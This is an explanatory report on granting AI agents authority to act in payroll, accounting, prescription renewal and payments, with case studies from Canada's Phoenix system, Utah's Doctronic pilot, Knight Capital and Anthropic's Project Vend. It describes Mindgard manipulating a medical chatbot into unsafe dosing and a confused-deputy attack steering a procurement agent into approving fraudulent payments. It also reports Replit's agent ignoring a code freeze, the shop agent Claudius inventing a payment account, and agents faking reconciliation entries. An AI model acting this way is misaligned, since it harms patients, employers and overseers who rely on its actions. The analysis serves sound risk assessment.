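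Phoenix also shows how an employer can lose the ability to correct payroll errors. The government removed the experienced advisers when it introduced the software. When the software failed, "the expertise needed to fix it was no longer there", said Sean O'Reilly, president of the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC, 2026). As a union leader he has an interest in keeping those jobs, but the auditors' staffing figures support him. In its own review of Phoenix, the Government of Canada (2026) accepts that it launched the system without thorough end-to-end testing on real, complex cases. An employer that dismisses its payroll staff because an agent seems to work would be taking a similar risk.

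### Canada's AI assistant

At the end of September 2025 the auditors counted a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions, affecting over 133,000 employees. Two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The department had set itself a target in 2023 of clearing everything that old by March 2026. On 25 March 2026 it still had 92,000 such cases, among 206,000 transactions waiting in all. (The larger number isn't comparable with the auditors' count, because it includes 74,000 transactions that were not yet late.)

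The Government of Canada began using an AI virtual assistant in 2024. At first the assistant had authority to read and recommend. It answered advisers' questions, citing documents, and did calculations for them, according to the government's *GC HR and Pay* (2024). The government later decided to have it automate new, simple cases so that advisers could spend their time on old and difficult ones.

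The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'* reported in June 2025 that the assistant was to clear 160,000 cases in 15 months. The official updates, *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, give 160,000 as the number of cases for which the government meant to build automation by June 2026, which is a smaller goal than closing them. Progress towards this target is hard to follow. The Government of Canada's summer 2025 update put it at 14.38%, and its tracker for 31 December put it at 9%. Public Services and Procurement Canada's March 2026 briefing gave 83%, but apparently of a lower target, 134,000 cases. Benay said at the briefing that the new capacity would go live in June.

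The department's monthly figures up to March 2026 therefore mostly cover the period before the handover. Automation processed 28% of transactions in the period ending in April 2025 and 24% in the period ending in March 2026. Over the twelve reporting periods, staff processed about 1.14 million transactions manually and automation processed about 346,000, a figure that does not separate the AI assistant from older tools. Cases more than a year old fell from 161,000 to 92,000 over the same periods. Automation may have freed some advisers to work on those cases, but people still did most of the processing. The department has also extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary workers at the pay centre to the end of 2026, with $36 million in extra funding, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*.

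The assistant's future authority is also unclear. A slide at the March briefing referred to capacity "to close and partially close cases". Closing a pay case will often mean changing someone's pay, so the phrase suggests that the assistant could make some changes itself, but it doesn't specify which changes would still need an adviser's approval.

The government is more cautious with Dayforce, the commercial system that will replace Phoenix from 2027. Kim Steele, the project's chief technology officer, said that the AI shown in a demonstration helped users find information and "wasn't making decisions". According to the Government of Canada's autumn 2025 update, staff calculate pay in both systems for the same employees and periods before the switch, and compare the results. The launch will also need consent from both the department that is moving and the project team. An employer could test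 an agent similarly by letting it propose corrections for several months without acting on them, and comparing each proposal with what the payroll staff did.

### What a £40 mistake costs

The cost of a payroll error can grow with each pay run until somebody finds it. In an invented example, an employer pays 10,000 workers about £2,000 a month each after tax. An agent with permission to update tax rules enters one threshold wrongly, and every worker receives £40 too much. The run costs £400,000 more than it should. If nobody notices until after the next run, the total overpayment is £800,000.

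The employer can correct the threshold in a minute, but it will need months to recover the money and will probably have to pay the missing tax to the tax authority before the workers have paid it back. If 300 of the workers have left, they owe up to £24,000 in total, but £80 each will hardly cover the cost of pursuing them, so the employer may write most of it off. If one in ten of the remaining 9,700 asks for an explanation or for time to pay, and each conversation takes 20 minutes, the payroll office needs about 320 hours, or two months of one clerk's time. It must also correct 20,000 payslips and the tax records behind them, and it can make new mistakes along the way. The workers did nothing wrong, and losing £80 from one month's pay will leave some of them short for a bill.

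Recovering overpayments causes more trouble the older the error is. Jennifer MacDougall, a Canadian public servant, received a letter in February 2026 seeking about $10,500 over a job she did between 2014 and 2018, for which she received back pay in 2019, according to CityNews' *Public servant 'scared' to retire due to problems with Phoenix pay system* (2026). She has been told that the information was entered incorrectly. She is contesting the debt and is afraid to take early retirement in case she gets another letter. Karine Chawla, who works for Canada's transport department, told The Canadian Press that the government wants $35,000 from her for overpayments going back to 2017, including money she has already repaid. She said she fears she won't get the information she needs to check the amount. No AI agent caused either claim, but a worker who gets such a letter has the same difficulty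 whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake.

An approval step would catch some errors easily. A manager who looks at the draft run will probably notice a clerk's salary of £40,000 for one month, or a payroll twice its usual size. The hypothetical tax error is harder to see. It raises the whole payroll by 2%, from £20 million to £20.4 million, and overtime or a few new starters could do the same. One of ADP's sample questions for its agent is "What pay elements have a variance of 10%?" A search of take-home pay at that threshold would find nothing, because each worker's pay also rises by only 2%. If each worker normally pays £250 in tax, a drop of £40 is 16%, so the same search of the tax line would flag all 10,000 workers.

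If a pay run containing an error is approved, the same error is harder to catch the next month, because a comparison with the previous month no longer shows a difference. The approver then has less reason to look closely, even without the tendency to trust a machine's output.

A reviewer can best catch this kind of error when the rule is changed, before the pay run. One person can check a new threshold against the tax authority's published figure in a few minutes, then run last month's pay under the old and new rules to see whose pay changes and by how much. The same person cannot meaningfully check 10,000 payslips. An agent that updates tax rules on its own, as Globalli describes, therefore has more power over wages than one that is allowed to correct individual payslips, even if a manager approves every pay run.

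### Keeping a company's books

Errors in a company's accounts also carry over from one month to the next. Tammy Lee's *AI In Accounting* explains that accountants close the books at the end of each month by checking that the company's records match outside facts, such as its bank statements and what its customers owe. Each month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance, so if an agent records a £3,000 refund as a sale in January, the February accounts start with the wrong balance. An agent that finds the mismatch in March has two months of entries to search.

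In the summer of 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of this work. The team gave leading language models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, asked them to close its books, and compared their accuracy with that of a certified accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* took the result as a sign that the models were not suited to accurate accounting. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result cannot establish what a current agent would do. The test's design is still good because it used a real company's records and gave errors time to build up.

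In 2026, DualEntry, a company that sells AI accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 questions, asking them, for example, to classify a transaction, write a ledger entry or reconcile a bank statement. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported a best score of 77.3% in an earlier round. Woosung Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, later gave the best score as 79.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, against 39.8% for the much older GPT-4. A Grok model came first in a further round, but no model reached 85%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026).

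A score of 79.2% means about 21 wrong answers out of 101, far too many for an agent that posts entries without review. The models are improving, and newer ones may score higher. DualEntry also has a commercial reason to publish such results, since it sells the controls that general-purpose models lack.

It is unclear whether the test understates or overstates how well AI would handle real accounts. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* says that the models were given little background information, had no connection to a live accounting system and kept no memory of earlier tasks. An agent that knows a company's suppliers and past entries might do better. But because each question started afresh, a wrong answer could not affect the next one, whereas in a real set of books it would. The DualEntry rounds are therefore not a repeat of AccountingBench with newer models.

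In reconciliation, an agent told to make the ledger agree with the bank statement can also follow that instruction literally by inventing an entry for the difference. Human bookkeepers have long known this trick. Because the totals match, an approver can detect it only by checking the invoice or receipt behind each entry.

Accountants can undo a wrong ledger entry more easily than a payroll office can recover a wrongly paid wage. They post a second entry that reverses the first, and both stay on record. It is therefore safer to let an agent make small changes to the ledger than to the payment file sent to the bank, provided that someone reviews them before the month closes. Ledger mistakes become expensive when people act on them before they are corrected, such as when a bank lends money on the basis of the accounts or the company pays a dividend out of profits it did not make.

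## Medical records and prescriptions

A clinic can correct an error in a patient's record, but it cannot take back a drug the patient has already swallowed. The US state of Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The state has published the agreement, its medical board's objections and some early results. Most other uses of AI in medicine need much less authority.

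### Reading, drafting, ordering and renewing

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, allergies and notes from earlier visits. An AI agent with permission to read it could summarise twenty years of notes before an appointment. If the summary leaves out a kidney problem, the doctor may choose the wrong drug, although she can still open the record and check. If the agent shows a pregnancy test result to the patient's employer, nobody can undo the disclosure.

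An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. According to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, many physicians say scribes reduce paperwork and burnout, while insurers and regulators worry that they inflate bills by documenting more diagnoses and more complex care. A draft has no effect until the clinician signs it. Suppose a patient says her father had a stroke, and the scribe lists the stroke as hers. A doctor signing forty notes at the end of the day may miss the error. The clinic can amend the note later, but by then other hospitals may have copies.

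An order is an instruction for someone else to act, such as for a laboratory to test blood, a pharmacist to supply a drug or a nurse to give it. An unnecessary blood test wastes some money and subjects the patient to a needle prick, but an order for ten times the right dose of a drug can kill unless the pharmacist or nurse stops it. Whether a hospital can undo a wrong order therefore depends on how long the order takes to reach the patient and whether anyone checks it before then.

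A renewal lets a pharmacy supply more of a drug the patient already takes. It can continue a treatment that a doctor would now stop or change. This risk is easy to miss because the dose stays the same and the patient has tolerated the drug so far. For example, a man takes metformin for diabetes, and his kidneys have weakened since his last blood test. He feels well, answers every question honestly and gets another 90 days' supply. The pharmacy can cancel the renewal until he collects it. After that, a doctor can tell him to stop taking the tablets but cannot reverse any harm they have done.

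### What Utah agreed to

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a free chatbot that gives people health information and offers them video visits with doctors for $39. In October 2025 it signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which took effect despite being called a draft. The agreement allows Doctronic to use its AI to authorise pharmacists to renew Utah residents' prescriptions. This gives the AI authority to execute, although the agreement delays full use of that authority. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year, and either party can end it at any time.

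A 2024 Utah law lets a state office temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Without the waiver, using AI to renew a prescription would break the state's licensing laws. The practice may also conflict with federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

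To get a renewal, a patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software matches the names and checks Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

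The original list of 192 drugs includes mild ones such as vitamin D and antihistamines, but also antidepressants, contraceptives, blood-pressure tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances (drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people may abuse them), injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and statins, even though the memo says recent blood tests are relevant to renewing them.

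Several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch and had the riskier drugs removed, but members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards later raised concerns about some that remained. In the May memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on the two blood thinners answer specific questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says the office has since removed one drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says it removed two.

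### How the doctor's review shrinks

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal the AI prepares before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that in the first phase, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. The agreement's drug list has nine categories, so this would mean 2,250 advance reviews, nine times as many as the agreement requires.

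Even a perfect result in the first phase would provide little evidence about rare errors. If physicians reviewed 250 cases and found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases.) After 1,250 clean cases, the upper limit would be 0.24%. If the service then handled 50,000 renewals a year, that rate would produce 120 dangerous ones. The later monthly samples would add evidence, but they would miss at least nine out of ten mistakes. A doctor might find a wrong 30-day renewal only after the patient had taken most of the tablets.

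So far, the state has moved more slowly than the agreement allows. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. News stories about an AI that renews prescriptions "without human oversight" therefore describe what the agreement may eventually permit. The state says it will begin the second phase only after the AI has been consistently safe in the first.

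### Results so far

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and referred the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory work. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

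At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would hold back about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them. Many would probably do no harm, since a doctor can hold back a renewal to ask for a blood test and then find nothing wrong. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, says agreement rose to 97% after a second review, which would leave about 22 disputed renewals.

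The slides for the medical board report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable standard, because doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs another test. But according to TechTarget, physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a recent hospital stay, the reviewer probably didn't know about it either, and both could make the same mistake. A stronger test would have a second doctor interview some of the patients independently, with their full records. The state has started an independent evaluation, though the slides do not describe its method.

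About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page that tracks the pilot. Doctronic rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These results are mildly encouraging about the AI working with a reviewing doctor, but they can't show how it would perform alone, because it had not yet done so.

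The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about the convenience of a service open all night and available in several languages, and about more thorough medical histories.

### Why good advice does not prove safe execution

Doctronic's application to the state relied partly on a study, co-written by both founders, of 500 remote urgent-care visits. The AI and board-certified clinicians agreed on the most likely diagnosis in 81% of cases and on treatment in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

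These results are encouraging for an AI adviser, but the study tested a different job from renewing prescriptions. Most urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint that needs a diagnosis, while a renewal requires checking whether anything has changed since an earlier diagnosis. The AI in the study also did not send prescriptions to a pharmacy.

Even a large trial in which AI advice made patients healthier would not show whether the AI could safely act alone, because doctors filter the advice. Suppose an AI gives good advice 95 times out of 100, and doctors catch four of the five mistakes. One patient in 100 then gets the wrong treatment. A hospital that looks only at this 1% might conclude that the AI is safe enough to act by itself, but without the doctor the rate would be 5%. An AI may also catch a doctor's mistakes, so part of the benefit of advice comes from having two chances to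 notice a problem, and removing the doctor leaves only one.

To estimate from an advice-only trial how safely an AI would act on its own, researchers would need to record its suggestions before the doctor sees them and count the harmful ones the doctor rejects. Utah's figures on disagreement come close to this and are more useful here than the 500-visit study. They still depend on doctors checking properly, since automation bias could raise the agreement rate even if the AI had not improved.

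### The security test

In March 2026, the security company Mindgard said it had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin, giving false information about methamphetamine and repeating false claims about vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, called such systems "some of the easiest things that I've broken in my entire career", according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). Mindgard had alerted Doctronic in January and said the flaws persisted. It tested the public chatbot, not Doctronic's renewal service in Utah, but argued that weaknesses in the underlying system could still matter there.

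Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, replied that Mindgard had shown only that a chatbot can produce unsafe text in a single session. He told MedCity News (2026) that the text "doesn't authorize a prescription" and did not change the system for anyone else. He added that the Utah service cannot renew controlled drugs or alter a treatment plan.

His reply is convincing about OxyContin, because the drug is not on the list and the state says hard stops prevent the service from dispensing controlled substances. Like an access token without permission to delete, this kind of limit works even if somebody talks the chatbot into ignoring its instructions.

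It is less convincing about the drugs on the list. The AI bases its decision to renew those partly on a conversation, so anyone who can steer the conversation may be able to influence the decision. Patients can also lie about side effects, as they sometimes do to doctors. The identity check and the pharmacy records limit what a liar can obtain, and the liar is the person most likely to be harmed. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit harm to "typical users", which leaves open how well they work against someone trying to defeat them.

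### Who answers for a mistake

Utah promised not to enforce certain licensing and conduct rules against Doctronic as long as the company follows the agreement. It made a similar promise to clinicians whose names appear on the prescriptions, if they do not deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies.

In its terms of service, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.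 According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if an AI error injures a patient, TechTarget reported. An injured patient might also have trouble proving the error, because the contract exempts the AI from remote-care providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The company must log each step of the AI's decision, and a lawyer could presumably demand the log. But the patient's next doctor is unlikely to see it, and may need to know why the AI assessed a renewal as safe.

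### What the AI cannot see

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that each refill needs a clinical decision, because a doctor may have to adjust the dose, spot a new drug interaction or check that the medicine still works. Without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals, in person or remotely.

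That answers the board's complaint for the first phase only. Later, the AI would have to detect on its own that a patient needs a new assessment, and it has less information than the patient's own doctor. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) observed that the AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. Patients can measure it at home and type in the reading, but the AI then depends on their equipment and honesty.

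Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses, allergies or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The May memo considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full record before renewing any prescription. The office decided against this. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that it record the reason if they decline.

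The office mainly argued that human prescribers often have no better information than the AI. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little review of each one, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office conceded that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets, and that an AI chatting by text lacks the other clues that a pharmacist or emergency doctor gets from seeing the patient.

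Least privilege is harder to apply here than in a payroll office. Doctronic's AI has limited permission to read records but will eventually have wide permission to act. Access to full records would make its decisions safer, but would also give it more private information to leak. The extra access is probably worth the risk for a system that will renew blood thinners, but probably not for one that renews only antihistamines.

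### More pilots and wider permissions

In October 2026, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. August AI's app will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic's does, and Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

Nolla Health's app goes further and starts new treatments. It scans a patient's face, scores the acne, and chooses one of eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and for the next 400 within about a week afterward. After that, a physician checks at least 10% a month, HealthDay reports. Starting a treatment requires the AI to make a diagnosis, which a renewal does not. But an acne cream is much less dangerous than a blood thinner, so the new permission may carry less risk than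 some of Doctronic's renewals. Nolla also met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The state has about 40 more proposals to evaluate and has asked the board for help. That workload may leave its reviewers less time to catch problems like the one with flecainide.

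### The argument from unmet need

Supporters of the pilot argue that patients who cannot reach a doctor are also at risk. Doctronic's proposal says all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. About 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, according to the May memo, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets during that wait may be worse off than someone who gets a renewal from an imperfect AI.

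The size of this harm is uncertain. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. The memo says only that researchers have associated it with about that many. The figure includes people who forget their medicine, can't afford it or dislike the side effects. Faster renewals help only those who would take the drug but cannot get it authorised, and pharmacists can already give some of these people an emergency refill for a month.

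The drugs that patients most need renewed on time also tend to be the riskiest to renew without a proper check. A patient who goes two weeks without apixaban can have a stroke, whereas missing an antihistamine for that long causes some sneezing. But apixaban can also cause serious bleeding, which makes it among the riskiest drugs on the list to renew unchecked. The argument from unmet need is strongest for a drug such as a preventive asthma inhaler, which is dangerous to interrupt and usually safe to continue. A list that weighed the risk of interrupting each drug against the risk of continuing it might be much shorter than 192.

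The argument also supports the first phase better than the later ones. When a patient in a rural county lacks an appointment, the AI can replace much of it by collecting the history and checking the pharmacy records. A doctor elsewhere in the state can then approve the renewal in a few minutes. Pavelle said in January, when doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that the whole process almost always took less than 30 minutes. If that included the doctor's review, dropping the review would save some of the doctor's time and part of the $4 fee, but patients would not get their medicine much sooner.

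## Payments and trading

An agent that pays suppliers has a mandate, a spending limit and a set of credentials. The mandate is the job the company has given it, such as paying invoices for goods that have arrived. The credentials are the keys, tokens or card details that a bank accepts as proof that a payment order comes from the company.

The bank can check the credentials and the limit, but it usually cannot check the mandate. Suppose a builders' merchant lets an agent pay invoices of up to £5,000. If the agent orders a payment of £4,800 for bricks that never arrived, the bank will send the money because the credentials are valid and the amount is within the limit. The merchant can have software enforce part of the mandate, for example by blocking any payment without a matching delivery note. The rest remains a written instruction, which the agent may ignore, as Replit's agent ignored a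 code freeze.

The merchant also needs to limit the agent's total daily spending, because an agent with only a £5,000 limit on each payment could make fifty payments in an afternoon and spend £250,000.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines a financial agent by its power to create or settle a financial obligation, so even a simple script counts if it can move money.

### How delegation lengthens

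A payment agent usually relies on other systems. Gong describes a chain in which a financial institution delegates a task to an agent, which relies on an AI model, an outside data provider, a digital wallet or another agent. Each of these may depend on software that someone else controls. The institution therefore needs to know whether the agent had permission to pay and whether every step that affected the money stayed within the mandate.

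At the builders' merchant, the payment agent might rely on a second agent that matches invoices to delivery notes, using another company's software to read the notes. If a supplier delivers 10 boxes of screws at £40 each but bills for 100, and the software misreads the delivery note as 100, the matching agent will report a match and the payment agent will overpay by £3,600, even though both agents stayed within their permissions. If four systems handle each payment in turn and each is right 99 times in 100, about four payments in 100 will contain an error, assuming that errors are independent and no later system catches them.

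Some of these chains may soon include agents that pay each other. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, has a payment system called x402 that lets agents buy data and online services with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Gong expects the earliest experiments to happen in decentralised finance, where programs trade on public blockchains without a bank, because software can already control a blockchain address. In regulated finance, someone must first open an account for the software, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable for mistakes. Gong does not claim that decentralised finance is safer. It avoids the delay of those checks, but a company that pays the wrong blockchain address usually has no bank to ask for help.

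### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance uses a hypothetical procurement agent to show how an outsider could exploit a chain of AI agents. The agent has broad access, and its permissions are checked only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs without checking them. An attacker who has taken over a minor tool uses it to send the procurement agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own permissions. It changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the approvals look routine in the logs.

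Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with wide access that someone tricks into doing what they are not allowed to do themselves. The finance system receives the request from the agent rather than directly from the attacker, confirms that the agent may pay suppliers, and pays. An accounts clerk would have the same weakness if he paid every bill the director's secretary sent him and the secretary passed on requests from strangers.

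Suppose the compromised tool converts invoices into text, and the attacker wants £60,000 sent to his own account. Limiting the agent's access would hinder him early. The agent needs to read contracts but not edit them. Without permission to edit, he cannot use it to put his bank details into a genuine supplier's contract, where they would make later payments look correct.

A fresh permission check on each request could stop the attack when the tool requests a payment, but only if the check covers who started the request. If the company checks only whether the procurement agent may pay suppliers, every request will pass. Checking who started the request would block the payment, because a program that converts invoices should not be allowed to order one. The cloud network that Malik and colleagues describe works this way. The check would fail if the attacker had taken over the account of an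 employee who is allowed to request payments.

A separate approver could catch a fraudulent payment just before it goes out if she has information the attacker has not tampered with. The payment will match a contract he has already altered, but if she phones the supplier on a number from last year's records, she will learn that it has not changed banks.

A spending limit would make the theft smaller but would not prevent it. With a limit of £10,000 a day, the attacker would need six days to take £60,000. A company that compares its bank statement with its orders every evening would lose about £10,000, while one that does this every Friday could lose £50,000.

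Better logs would shorten the delay. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent uses and keeping the logs where agents cannot alter them. If an invoice converter ordered payments, an auditor could spot it at once in a log that lists the tool behind each request.

The check on who started the request is probably the most worthwhile safeguard, because it directly addresses the confused deputy problem and takes no staff time on ordinary payments. The company should also have a spending limit, which works even when nobody understands what has gone wrong.

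### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, had no automatic limit on its total trading when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI. The failure is unusually well documented because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated it. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

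According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could then no longer stop once an order was filled.

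In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the programme opened on 1 August, the flag started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

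Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Other investors also got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

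Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. People were in charge throughout, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

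The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. On average, Knight added almost $2.5 million to its unwanted positions every second, so a working limit would have started blocking orders in about a second. It might also have blocked some legitimate trades, because the account held positions from several sources, but Knight would gladly have accepted that.

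### Limits that were already compulsory

US brokers were already required to have pre-trade limits when the failure happened, because the SEC had adopted its market access rule almost two years earlier, in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block orders that are too large or too far from a sensible price, that look like duplicates, or that would take a customer or the firm past a set capital limit. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply.

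The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given brokers a strong reason to check their limits.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. A company can make the same mistake with an AI agent if it responds to each incident by forbidding only the exact action that caused it.

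### What trading software teaches about AI agents

Knight's loss is strong evidence for limits that work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders whether the cause was old code, a typing error or an AI model's mistake. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. A company can check a payment agent in a similar way by confirming that the day's payments total no more than the day's approved invoices.

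Checking an agent's actions against its instructions is harder when the agent has discretion. Knight's customers had asked for a specific number of shares, so anything above that number was wrong. An instruction to buy office furniture at a good price contains no such figure, and an agent following it could overpay by 20% on every desk without breaking a limit.

Fixed-rule software is also easier to repair, because engineers can reproduce the failure, find the faulty code and fix it. An agent's failure may not recur when they run the same case again. An agent that reads emails and chats with customers can also be persuaded to buy shares, which could not have happened with Knight's router.

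A language model usually takes seconds to reach a decision, so a single agent would struggle to match the roughly 1,500 trades a second that Knight's software made. This slower pace may give someone time to step in, but that advantage disappears if the agent writes or starts a conventional trading program, as a coding agent easily could.

An AI agent might have helped Knight. With read-only access, it could have noticed 97 emails naming a function that the firm had retired nine years earlier, and alerted an engineer before the market opened. Supporters of agents in finance have a good case for this kind of work, because it addresses a weakness in human monitoring and gives the agent no power over money.

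### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic tested an agent's judgement about money on a much smaller scale by having a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Anthropic ran the test with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, whose staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

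Anthropic reported that Claudius lost money in the first phase. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. When an employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but offered them again within days.

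For a time the agent also told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. A spending limit would not catch this, because it covers only money going out. The shop would need to put its account details somewhere the agent could not change them, such as on the checkout screen.

The second phase went better. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave it better tools, according to *Project Vend* (2025). Money-losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

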